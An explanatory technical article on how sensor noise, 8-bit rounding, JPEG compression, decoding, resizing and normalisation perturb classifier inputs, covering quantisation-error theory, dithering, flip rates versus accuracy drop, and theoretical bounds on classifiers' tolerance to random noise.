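# How Rounding, Preprocessing and Sensor Noise Affect Classifier Predictions

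## How deployment changes a classifier's input

A classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a row of sensor readings. Developers train and test it on a stored collection of inputs, which the same software has usually prepared in the same way. Once the classifier is in use, a different camera may take the picture, a messaging service may compress it again, and a phone's own library may decode and resize it. Each step changes the numbers that reach the model, mostly by amounts a viewer wouldn't notice. The predicted label usually stays the same, but sometimes these changes alter it.

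Engineers call such differences noise, which is a little misleading because much of the difference is not random. A given decoder turns a given file into the same pixel values every time. Where in the chain a difference arises matters because repeating a measurement averages out random errors but not errors that the software repeats.

### The classifier as a function

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of d numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which gives d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) defines the classifier as a function f from these d numbers to L scores, one for each class. The predicted label, g(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x), is the class k with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted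 class changes. The distance from x to the boundary is the length of the shortest change r for which g(x + r) ≠ g(x). This distance depends on how length is measured, for instance as Euclidean length or as the largest change to any single value.

Let x be the reference input and x + n the input that the classifier receives, so that n is the input noise. The prediction flips when g(x + n) ≠ g(x). This notation requires no assumptions about n, since any two images of the same size differ by some n. Treating n as random, as independent of x, or as averaging to zero adds an assumption.

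The reference input x depends on the question. For sensor noise, x is the picture that a noiseless sensor would have recorded, which nobody observes. For a change of software, x is the input that the training software produces from the same file. When two phones photograph the same scene, either picture could equally serve as x, and only the disagreement between the two predictions is of interest.

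### From the scene to the model

| Stage | What changes | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Photon counts fluctuate and the electronics add noise | Mostly chance, afresh at each exposure; brightness affects the size |
| Camera processor | Colour, contrast, sharpness, fine texture | The maker's settings and the content of the picture |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Each value moves by up to half a level | A fixed rule and the exact value before rounding |
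| Compression | Fine detail and colour resolution | The encoder, its quality setting and the content |
| Decoding and resizing | Pixel values shift, most of all near edges | The software library and the content |
| Normalising | The scale of the numbers | Fixed constants |

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which turns arriving photons into electric charge. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average collects a slightly different number at each exposure. This variation is called shot noise, and its standard deviation is √N. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a draft textbook chapter from MIT, gives the example of a highlight that collects 10,000 photons, with a standard deviation of 100, and a shadow that collects 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The highlight has ten times as much noise as the shadow, but its noise is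 1% of its signal, compared with 10% in the shadow. The electronics then add read noise as they convert the charge into a digital number. Read noise does not depend on brightness and is approximately Gaussian with mean zero.

*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard noise model for dim scenes. The recorded value is the clean signal I plus shot noise, read noise, banding and rounding error. Shot noise has variance K·I, where K is the gain, the number of digital units per detected electron. Read noise adds a constant variance σ², so the two together have variance K·I + σ², which rises linearly with brightness. Banding is a random offset shared by all the pixels in a row, so even at this stage the errors in neighbouring pixels are not fully independent.

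In poor light the errors also stop averaging to zero. Even with no light, a sensor reports a small positive value called the black level, which the camera subtracts. The true black level drifts with temperature and exposure time, so the subtraction can be slightly wrong for every pixel. Night photography may then amplify the signal, along with this error, 100 to 200 times. Mohammadi and colleagues identify the error as a primary source of false colour in low-light pictures. Clipping adds a further bias because a recorded value cannot fall below zero, so a nearly black pixel loses the negative half of its noise and comes out too bright on average.

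Phone cameras are more prone to noise than larger cameras. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 in many single-lens reflex cameras, and its small aperture collects about a hundredth of the light. The phone has to amplify the resulting signal, which also amplifies the noise.

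The image signal processor, a dedicated chip, then turns the sensor's readings into a picture. Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures only one colour. The processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the values in a colour photograph are interpolated. It also corrects for the colour of the light, compresses the range of brightness with a tone curve, smooths away noise and sharpens edges. These operations also change the sensor's noise. Interpolation and smoothing spread one pixel's error over its neighbours. A tone curve T multiplies a small error at intensity I by the slope T′(I), so a curve that brightens the shadows amplifies the noise there. *ELVIS* (2025), a method for finding objects in dark video, leaves the spatially correlated artefacts of this processing out of its noise model because they vary between camera processors.

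Many phones also merge several exposures. Google's HDR+ method combines two to eight frames, and averaging m identical frames of a still scene reduces random noise by a factor of √m. Where something has moved, the method relies more on a single frame, so those parts of the finished picture are noisier than the rest.

A conventional processor always produces the same picture from the same readings and settings, but the manufacturer chooses the settings. Delbracio and colleagues note that two makers can tune the same chip differently, and that cameras for Asian and South American markets often have slightly more vivid colours than those for Europe and North America. Manufacturers tune for pleasing photographs, and *RAW-Adapter* (2025), which adapts vision models to unprocessed sensor data, points out that many of the processor's operations prioritise picture quality over machine vision. If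 a classifier is trained on one maker's pictures, another maker's pictures will therefore differ systematically from its training data, and averaging over many photographs will not remove the difference.

Some newer processors also invent detail. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) show a licence plate on which AI-based zoom has turned R and M into A and N, and a QR code that becomes unreadable after low-light enhancement. They consider most invented content benign because it amounts to sharper edges and textures. In the licence-plate case, though, x and x + n show different plates, so the correct label may also have changed.

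The camera then reduces the number of levels. Sensors record 10 to 14 bits per value (1,024 to 16,384 levels), while finished pictures usually have 8 to 10 bits. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a system for detecting objects in raw images, describes the usual last steps as rounding to 8 bits and then lossy JPEG or HEIF compression, sometimes with reduced colour resolution. Eight bits give 256 levels, and rounding moves a value by at most half the gap between adjacent levels. Whether that error behaves like random noise depends on the signal.

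JPEG compression uses a different kind of rounding. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns and rounds the weight of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine detail. Dense foliage therefore loses much more than a smooth sky. Rounding one weight can change all 64 pixels in a block.

An image file may be compressed more than once. For *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026) assembled 324 camera originals with a median size of 12.19 megapixels. A second set of originals and copies from Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp had a median of 1.23 megapixels. A classifier that accepts uploads may receive the same photograph as an original or as a copy from any of these platforms.

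Before the model can use the file, software has to decode it. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment systems, traces the differences between decoders to the step that turns cosine patterns back into pixels, where some libraries use a faster, less exact calculation. Some hardware decoders also output pictures in a compact video format, and converting them back to red, green and blue changes the values slightly. Occasionally a decoder produces no usable image. Of the twelve decoders that Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested, one failed on all 276 WhatsApp files with an unusual header, and only three returned an ordinary colour image from a valid file with four colour components.

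Resizing discards far more information. A 224 by 224 model input has 50,176 pixels, so if a 12.19-megapixel photograph is used uncropped, each input pixel represents about 243 original ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of them, simple bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of four, and area averaging uses them all. The method also affects how much sensor noise remains. If the pixel errors were independent, averaging 243 pixels would reduce the typical error about sixteenfold, averaging four would at most halve it, and copying one would leave it unchanged. *SysNoise* adds that two software packages can produce different results even when they nominally use the same interpolation method.

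Finally, the software normalises the values. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) scales each value to between 0 and 1, then applies the customary constants, subtracting a mean (0.485 for red) and dividing by a standard deviation (0.229 for red). A difference of one pixel level in red becomes about 0.017 on the new scale, which is useful for comparing noise sizes across papers. Iglovikov ran eight software paths from JPEG file to finished batch and warns that the same recipe does not guarantee identical pixels, because crop offsets, padding, interpolation and arithmetic can differ.

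*SysNoise* treats such mismatches as random, on the grounds that training a separate model for each kind of hardware is impractical. They are random only in the sense that the developer doesn't know which device will be used. Any one device normally produces the same pixels from the same file every time, whereas a second photograph has new sensor noise. *SysNoise* also classes decoder and resizing differences as independent of the input, but only the rule each library follows can be independent of it. The resulting pixel differences depend on the image, so nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing agree exactly on a plain grey wall but differ at the edge of a door frame.

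### Sound and sensor tables

An audio clip passes through similar stages. The microphone and its amplifier add random hiss, and the phone's noise suppression alters the signal in ways that depend on the sound. The converter rounds each sample, often to 16 bits, and a codec discards detail that listeners would hardly hear. Software then resamples the clip and often turns it into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time.

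Instruments add random error and slow drift to a table of sensor readings, the logger rounds the values, and later software converts units, fills gaps and rescales columns. Such a table may have only 20 columns (d = 20), and a single rounded value can determine the prediction. Suppose a rule raises an alarm at 37.5 °C. A logger with one decimal place records a true temperature of 37.46 °C as 37.5, which triggers the alarm.

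### Neighbouring problems

In machine learning, quantisation can refer to a model's inputs or its weights. Input quantisation rounds the values in x without changing the function f. Weight quantisation stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which makes the classifier a slightly different function of the same x. A deployed system often does both. Iglovikov's pipelines deliver their images as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which is very mild input quantisation because neighbouring numbers in the relevant range are at most 0.002 apart, about a ninth of a pixel level.

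An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone has searched for. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines it as the smallest change that flips the label, so its length equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Input noise n that is shorter than this distance, measured the same way, cannot flip the prediction, whatever its direction. Longer noise may flip it, depending largely on its direction, which nobody has chosen.

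Changes in the scene itself are different because they leave no x to compare the input with. If snow has covered a road sign, no version of the input shows the sign without snow. *SysNoise* puts snow, frost and blur in a separate class of natural noises. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since nightfall both changes the scene and increases sensor noise relative to the signal.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

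Suppose a developer runs 1,000 inputs through two versions of a pipeline. With the second version, 40 predictions go from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but at least 78 predictions (7.8%) flip. Others may have changed from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. If *a* inputs go from right to wrong, *b* from wrong to right and *c* from one wrong label to another, out of *N*, the accuracy drop is (*a* − *b*)/*N* and the flip rate is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/*N*. The drop can never exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero while the flip rate is large. Instability is the fraction of inputs that are right in one environment and wrong in another. With two environments it equals (*a* + *b*)/*N*, which is exactly 7.8% here.

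Gains and losses nearly cancel, which may seem odd because there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines the same puzzle in language models after weight quantisation. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%, flipped under all but one scheme. These figures count only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise them by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tasks.

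They attribute the cancellation to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme accordingly changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. There were fewer wrong answers than right ones, but the wrong answers that changed became correct somewhat more often than chance would predict.

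These percentages come from language models with altered weights, so they don't measure how many image predictions flip after rounding. The reasoning about margins still applies, because a small margin is easy to overturn whether the disturbance is in the weights or the input. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) draws the same parallel: the number of changed decisions depends on how many margins are close to zero.

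How much these effects matter depends on how people use the predictions. A traffic survey that needs only the daily number of lorries can tolerate changed predictions that cancel out in the total. Cancellation doesn't help when individual predictions matter, as when a patient photographs a mole with two phones and gets two different answers, a moderation system removes a picture but allows a recompressed copy, or an alarm switches on and off between nearly identical video frames.

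A classifier is most exposed to input changes when one model serves many devices, as in a phone app, or when a hardware vendor supplies a decoder that the developer cannot inspect. It is least exposed in a setting such as a factory line with one fixed camera, bright and constant lighting, and software unchanged since training. Sensor noise is then the main remaining source of variation, and the bright light keeps it small relative to the signal.

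## When rounding error behaves like random noise

A quantiser with step size Δ replaces each value x with the nearest allowed level Q(x), so the error e = Q(x) − x always lies between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2. As x rises through one step, the error falls linearly from +Δ/2 to −Δ/2, then jumps back up when x crosses into the next step.

Bennett (1948), in *Spectra of Quantized Signals*, used this sawtooth to work out the noise in digitally coded telephone speech. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, e is equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2. Its density is 1/Δ, its mean is zero and its variance is

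(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with the integral running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2.

The typical rounding error, measured by its standard deviation, is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ, where Δ is the step between levels. At 8 bits the step is one pixel level, so the typical error is 0.29 levels. At 3 bits there are eight levels, so Δ is about 32 and the typical error is about 9.2 pixel levels. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different convention, with the lowest level at black and the highest at white, which makes the 3-bit step 255/7 = 36.4 and the typical error 10.5. Under either convention, each bit removed roughly doubles the error.

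Franceschi and colleagues apply this model to classifiers to predict how many bits an image needs. They treat the input noise n as a random point in a cube of side Δ, independent of the image. This assumes that each pixel's error has a variance of Δ²/12 and is also unrelated to the pixel's value and to the errors in neighbouring pixels.

### Conditions for the model

The input x determines the rounding error e exactly, so the two can't be independent, but they can be uncorrelated, which is enough for many calculations. Widrow, Kollár and Liu (1996), in *Statistical Theory of Quantization*, explain when this happens. The error is uniform if cutting the distribution of x into strips one rounding step wide and stacking them gives a flat total.

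The error is uniform if and only if the input's characteristic function φ(u) = E[exp(iux)], the Fourier transform of its distribution, is zero at every non-zero multiple of 2π/Δ. If φ is also zero at all frequencies beyond a point just below 2π/Δ, the error is uncorrelated with the input. Signals with a limited range, such as pixel values, can meet this stronger condition only approximately.

The approximation can be very accurate. For Gaussian values with standard deviation σ and rounding step Δ, the density of the error differs from uniform by a fraction of about 2·exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²). The fraction is about five parts in a billion when σ equals one step, 1.4% at half a step and nearly 60% at a quarter of a step. Widrow and colleagues therefore give σ > Δ as a rule of thumb for Gaussian inputs, and warn that most other distributions need much finer steps.

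Neighbouring pixels raise a further difficulty because their values are usually similar. *Digital Signal Processing for Beam Instrumentation* (2026), a lecture text, restricts the uniform model to signals that move by many steps between samples. Bennett's analysis shows how much this matters. If neighbouring Gaussian values have correlation ρ, the correlation between their rounding errors is approximately

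(6/π²) Σₖ (1/k²) · exp(−4π²k²(1 − ρ)σ²/Δ²), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Suppose the pixel values in a picture have a standard deviation of 60 levels and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.99, so that neighbours typically differ by 8.5 levels. At 8 bits, this difference is many rounding steps, and the formula gives almost no correlation between the neighbours' rounding errors. At 3 bits, the difference is about a quarter of a step, and the correlation between the errors is about 0.15.

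Widrow and colleagues are more optimistic, stating that when the rounding step Δ equals the input's standard deviation σ, inputs with 99% correlation produce rounding errors with only 1% correlation. Bennett's formula gives 44%, which is more plausible because inputs this correlated typically differ by only a seventh of a step and so mostly round the same way. The formula gives about 1% when the input correlation is 90%.

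### Where the model fails

A picture can have a wide range of values overall while parts of it hardly vary. Suppose a patch of evenly lit wall has a true brightness of 100.3 and no noise. Every pixel rounds to 100, so every error is −0.3, and the average error over a million pixels is still −0.3. If the brightness changes slowly, rounding produces bands. When values are rounded to multiples of 32, a sky that brightens smoothly from 100 to 125 becomes two flat stripes, at 96 and 128, with an edge between them that was not in the scene.

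The uniform model fails in the same way when a simple signal is rounded coarsely. Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992), in *Quantization and Dither*, simulated rounding a pure tone that spanned only four steps from trough to peak. The error visibly followed the tone, and its energy was concentrated in sharp peaks at multiples of the tone's frequency, whereas the model predicts energy spread evenly across frequencies. The model can also overestimate the error. Rounding a scanned page to two levels loses nothing if every pixel is already exactly black or white, but the model predicts a very large error.

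Clipping can cause errors larger than half a step. If a lamp should register 300 on a scale that ends at 255, the error is −45, and every pixel that is too bright has a negative error. *Quantization bias for digital correlators* (2018) finds a middle range of signal strengths in which the uncorrelated model agrees with exact formulas to about 0.07%. For stronger signals, clipping dominates and the error correlates with the input. The usable range widens as the number of levels grows, which is another reason the model suits 8 bits better than 3.

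Repeated rounding can make errors add up. *Automatic Quantization for Physics-Based Simulation* (2022) describes a calculation in which every step has the same error, −0.4Δ. The same could happen in a photo editor that brightens a pixel of value 100 by 0.4 levels ten times and rounds after each edit. The pixel would stay at 100 when it should have reached 104, an error of 4 levels. Ten independent rounding errors would typically add up to only about 0.9 levels. Rounding again without an edit in between adds no error, because the value is already on a level.

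Some software reduces bit depth by discarding the lowest bits, which always rounds down. If the discarded bits are evenly distributed, going from 8 bits to 3 this way darkens the picture by 15.5 levels on average, a shift that a zero-mean noise model does not include.

### Dithering

Dither is noise that an engineer adds on purpose before rounding. If the wall's true pixel value is 100.3, adding uniform noise between −0.5 and +0.5 makes about 30% of the pixels round to 101 and the rest to 100. Individual pixels are no more accurate than before, but the average over the patch is now close to the true value.

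The strongest result comes from subtractive dithering, in which the system adds uniform noise U one step wide, rounds, and then subtracts the same U, giving the output Q(x + U) − U. Wherever x lies within its step, x + U is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, so the error is uniform and independent of x. This is Schuchman's theorem, which *HyperQuant* (2026) uses to compress AI models. Lipshitz and colleagues credit the first use of subtractive dithering to Roberts, who applied it to video pictures in the early 1960s. The theorem assumes an unlimited range of levels, and *Channel Capacity under the Subtractive Dithered Quantization Model* (2026) notes that in a real converter the chance of exceeding the range must be small.

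Subtracting the noise is often impractical because the receiver needs an exact copy of it, and any edits made to the picture in between would have to be applied to that copy too. If the noise stays in, the total error cannot be independent of the input, but Lipshitz and colleagues show that the right dither can still keep the error's mean and variance constant.

| Method | Mean error for a given input | Error variance for a given input | Typical error at 3 bits (Δ = 32) |
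|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | Anything from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 | None, since the error is fixed | 9.2 levels if inputs fill the steps evenly |
| Uniform dither, subtracted afterwards | Zero | Δ²/12 | 9.2 levels |
| Uniform dither one step wide, left in | Zero | From 0 on a level to Δ²/4 halfway between levels | 0 to 16 levels, depending on the input |
| Triangular dither two steps wide, left in | Zero | Δ²/4 | 16 levels |

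Triangular dither is the sum of two independent uniform noises, each one step wide. It raises the error power to three times that of the uniform model, the smallest increase that makes both the error's mean and variance constant. Lipshitz and colleagues recommend it for sound because listeners in their informal tests could not tell the remaining error from steady hiss. A classifier might react differently to the extra noise. *A Low-Complexity Speech Codec Using Parametric Dithering for ASR* (2025) applies triangular dither to low-bit audio for speech recognition, because plain rounding at low resolution leaves errors that correlate strongly with the signal and with their own earlier values.

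The noise already present from the sensor can have the same effect. By the Gaussian formula above, noise with a standard deviation of half a level makes the 8-bit rounding error uniform to within 1.4%, even in a photograph of a blank wall. Many dim photographs have that much noise before the camera smooths it away. At 3 bits, the same effect would take noise of about 16 of the 8-bit levels, which would ruin most pictures.

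In the main test of the uniform model on classifiers, Franceschi and colleagues found that most images kept their label at about 3 bits, but they dithered the rounded images to make them look better. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about plain rounding, which turns smooth areas into bands.

### Small noise near a threshold

In practice, a value often already contains some small noise before rounding, and rounding can either remove that noise or enlarge it.

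Suppose a pixel is rounded to 3 bits, with levels at 96 and 128 and a threshold at 112. If the clean value is 100 and the noise is +5, both 100 and 105 round to 96, so rounding removes the noise. If the clean value is 110, the same noise raises it to 115. The clean value then rounds to 96 and the noisy one to 128, so rounding increases the difference from 5 to 32.

Rounding preserves the average change caused by noise but increases the mean square change. Suppose the clean value is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step of size Δ, and noise shifts it by an amount a smaller than Δ. The shift crosses a threshold with probability a/Δ, and each crossing changes the output by Δ, so the average change is still a. The mean square change rises from a² to aΔ. With a = 5 and Δ = 32, about 16% of pixels change, and the root-mean-square difference grows from 5 levels to 12.6.

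The same arithmetic applies at 8 bits. If two decoders compute values that differ by 0.1 levels before the final rounding, about 10% of their output pixels will differ by a full level.

Bennett described how rounding can remove noise completely in digital telephony. The transmitted values already sit on the allowed levels, so a receiver can restore them perfectly by rounding as long as the interference stays below half the gap between levels. Researchers hoped for a similar benefit when they proposed rounding pixels as a defence against adversarial perturbations. Chen and colleagues found that, against attackers who knew about the rounding, it helped greatly only on the simplest images.

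On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are close to black or white. Rounding them to two levels raised a standard model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack only from 4.2% to 9.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 83.7%. Retraining on rounded images raised accuracy under attack to 28.1%, still far below the MNIST result.

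Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the many pixels in a photograph that lie near a threshold, where a tiny change is enough to move them to another level. The averages above are consistent with this explanation. When pixel values are spread evenly within the rounding steps, rounding preserves a coordinated pattern of small changes on average, because the few pixels that cross a threshold move by a full step and so compensate for the many that don't move.

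### JPEG and resizing errors

JPEG rounds the weights of cosine patterns, so its errors start in those weights and only later become pixel errors. Watson explains in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that each of the 64 patterns in a block has its own step size, and that the JPEG standard lets the user choose these sizes.

Suppose one pattern has a true weight of 15 and a step of 40. The weight rounds to zero, so the decoded block lacks that pattern. With the usual scaling, where the squared weights and the squared pixel values have the same sum, losing the pattern causes an error of 15/8 ≈ 1.9 levels per pixel (RMS). A single number determines all 64 pixel errors, so they vary together as a wave.

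This also makes the error depend on the picture. Where fine detail is weak, most of its weights round to zero, and the error is the lost detail with its sign reversed. Robertson and Stevenson (*DCT quantization noise in compressed images*, 2005) derive the pixel error from a statistical model of the rounded weights and find that this error is generally correlated between pixels and varies across the image.

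Unlike rounding error, the difference between two resizing methods usually grows in proportion to the picture's contrast. Most common methods are linear, so each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. If one program computes Ax and another computes Bx from the same picture x, their outputs differ by n = (A − B)x, apart from the final rounding. Doubling the contrast of the picture doubles n. At a sharp edge between 50 and 200, a method that copies the nearest pixel may return 50 where a method that averages the two sides returns 125, a difference of 75 levels.

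Rounding error looks more random with finer steps because even tiny changes in x move the error through many cycles of its sawtooth. A linear difference n = (A − B)x has no such cycles. Its covariance with x is (A − B)C, where C is the covariance matrix of the pictures. This covariance is generally not zero and does not shrink as the bit depth increases.

An additive random model can still describe such errors across a large collection of images. Suppose the errors have mean μ and covariance Σ over the collection, and a linear classifier multiplies the pixels by weights w. The errors then shift its score by wᵀμ on average, with variance wᵀΣw. Franceschi and colleagues allow any Σ in their analysis of Gaussian noise, so it covers errors that are correlated between pixels. They assume a mean of zero, however, so a systematic shift, such as one camera maker's warmer colours, needs separate treatment.

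Ignoring the correlations between errors can give badly wrong answers. For example, a feature might average the 64 pixels of a JPEG block, each with a typical error of one level. If the errors were independent, the average would typically move by 1/8 of a level. If the whole error comes from rounding the block's mean brightness, all 64 pixels move together and the average moves by a full level. If it comes from rounding any other cosine pattern, the average doesn't move, because those patterns sum to zero over the block.

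Because the software repeats its errors exactly, a probability from a model that treats them as random noise describes the whole collection of images. A 2% chance that recompression flips a prediction means about 2 in 100 images should flip, and the same images should flip each time.

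## How much random noise a classifier can tolerate in theory

The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier with two classes, which has a flat decision boundary. The classifier multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b. Input noise n affects the prediction only by adding a single number, w·n, to the score. The prediction flips when w·n has the opposite sign to f(x) and a larger absolute value.

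### Worst-case noise and random noise

Suppose each pixel may change by at most t levels. The score changes most when every pixel moves by the full t in the direction that suits the sign of its weight. The total change is then t(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), written t‖w‖₁. The smallest t that can flip the prediction is therefore

t* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

This is the distance to the boundary, measured by the largest change to any single pixel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same sign rule and notes that high dimension helps an attacker because the effects of many small changes add up instead of cancelling out.

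Rounding errors have no such coordination. Under the uniform model, each pixel's error has variance Δ²/12 and is independent of the others, so w·n has mean zero and variance Δ²‖w‖₂²/12, where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian as long as no few terms dominate it. The flip probability is then

P(flip) ≈ Φ(−√12 · |f(x)| / (Δ‖w‖₂)),

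where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Let z_ε be the number of standard deviations that such a variable exceeds with probability ε, for example 2.17 for ε = 1.5%. Since |f(x)| = t*‖w‖₁, the flip probability reaches ε at the step size

Δ = (√12 / z_ε) · (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) · t*.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures how widely the classifier spreads its weight across inputs. It equals √d when all weights have the same size, about 0.80√d when they are random Gaussian numbers, and √k when k inputs have equal weight and the rest have none. Coordinated changes to d pixels have a total effect proportional to d, while random changes mostly cancel, so their total effect is proportional to √d. The classifier can therefore tolerate random noise that is larger than worst-case noise by a factor of order √d.

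The advantage disappears when a single input decides the prediction, as in the temperature alarm with its threshold at 37.5 °C. The ratio is then 1, and the central limit theorem no longer applies. Once Δ/2 exceeds t*, the flip probability is exactly 1/2 − t*/Δ. It reaches 1.5% at Δ = 2.06t*, when the largest possible rounding error is only 3% above the worst-case distance.

The Euclidean distance to the boundary is r = |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the classifier tolerates independent noise with a standard deviation of r/z_ε per pixel, regardless of d. The factor √d appears because the total length of such noise is about √d times its standard deviation per pixel, and nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. Increasing an image's resolution therefore raises the tolerated noise per pixel only if it also increases r.

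### Proofs for linear classifiers

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves the √d result for noise of a fixed length η in a uniformly random direction. The tolerance at level ε is the largest η for which the flip probability is at most ε. For ε below 1/12, the average tolerance over the data lies between C₁√d and C₂√d times the average distance to the boundary, with C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε). At ε = 1%, C₁ is 0.31 and C₂ is 1.07. The Gaussian approximation gives 1/z_ε = 0.43, which falls between them.

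In the proof, noise of length η flips the prediction only if its component towards the boundary exceeds r, which is a fraction τ = r/η of the noise's length. The directions that satisfy this condition form a cap on the sphere of all directions, and the cap covers at most 2·exp(−τ²d/2) of the surface. In high dimension, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, so almost every random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary. Setting the cap's share equal to ε and solving for η gives the lower bound, and a matching lower limit on the cap's size gives the upper bound.

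The same work tests the result on linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. For distinguishing handwritten 4s from 5s in 784-pixel images scaled to length 1, the average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the average tolerance to random noise at ε = 1% was 0.97. The ratio of 12 matches the predicted √784/2.33 = 12.0. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24, compared with a predicted 23.8. Support vector machines with curved polynomial boundaries had similar ratios, between about 10 and 24.

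Franceschi and colleagues extend the theory to many kinds of noise. They fix a noise distribution, multiply the noise by a scale α, and define robustness at level ε as the smallest α at which the flip probability reaches ε. They mainly study noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, the set of vectors n whose p-norm (Σ|nᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) is at most 1. When p = ∞, the ball is a cube and the noise models rounding error. When p = 2, it is an ordinary ball, and when p = 1, the noise is sparse, like isolated black and white specks.

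Their theorem compares this robustness with the worst-case distance in the same norm. The ratio of the two lies between two constants, which depend only on ε, times

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

For p = ∞ this factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, as in the calculation above. For p = 2 it is √d for all weights. If w points in a random direction, the factor is of order √d for every p above 1, and about √(2d ln d) for p = 1.

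Franceschi and colleagues prove the lower bound by applying Markov's inequality to (w·n)², since a non-negative quantity with a small average can't often be large. For the upper bound they use the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which guarantees that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given fraction of its average with at least a certain probability. Neither step needs the central limit theorem, and both also cover weights concentrated on a few inputs. However, the constants are loose or unspecified, so the theorem establishes how tolerance grows with d without giving the number of bits an image needs.

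### Noise with unequal or correlated errors

For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the score change w·n is exactly Gaussian, with variance wᵀΣw. Franceschi and colleagues fix the scale by giving Σ a trace of 1, so that the noise has a mean squared length of 1, and find that its tolerated scale exceeds the Euclidean distance r by a factor of order

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂.

For a linear classifier, the exact factor is this ratio divided by z_ε. If the noise is independent with equal variance in every pixel, then Σ = I/d and the ratio is √d. Otherwise, the ratio depends on how much of the noise lies along w.

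If the noise changes every pixel by the same random amount, the ratio is 1 for a classifier that adds up all pixels with equal weights, so the √d advantage disappears. The ratio is infinite for a classifier whose weights sum to zero, such as one that compares the left half of the image with the right.

Franceschi and colleagues also prove that for a random direction w, the ratio is close to √d with high probability, provided Tr(Σ²) is small. When the noise has equal variance along k perpendicular directions and none elsewhere, Tr(Σ²) equals 1/k, so the noise must vary along many independent directions to meet this condition. If it varies along only a few, the tolerance can differ greatly between classifiers and between images.

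### Nonlinear classifiers

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the theory needs a limit on the curvature. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures curvature by fitting balls inside each class's region that touch the boundary. The curvature κ is 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits where the boundary bends most sharply.

The analysis also covers a mixture of random and worst-case noise, in which someone picks a random m-dimensional subspace and searches it for the shortest perturbation that flips the label. For a linear classifier, this perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the distance r, because projecting w onto the subspace shortens it by a factor of about √(m/d). With m = 1, the noise has a random direction and the factor is of order √d. With m equal to 1% of d, the perturbation is only about 10 times as long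 as a full attack needs.

For nonlinear classifiers, the same scaling holds if κr is at most 0.2·m/d divided by a constant greater than 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image and m = 1, the boundary's radius of curvature R must then be more than 750,000 times r, the distance to the boundary. The condition is this strict because random noise moves mostly parallel to the boundary, so it typically needs a length of about √d·r to reach a flat boundary at distance r. Over that length, a boundary with radius R curves away from its tangent plane by about d·r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than d·r/2.

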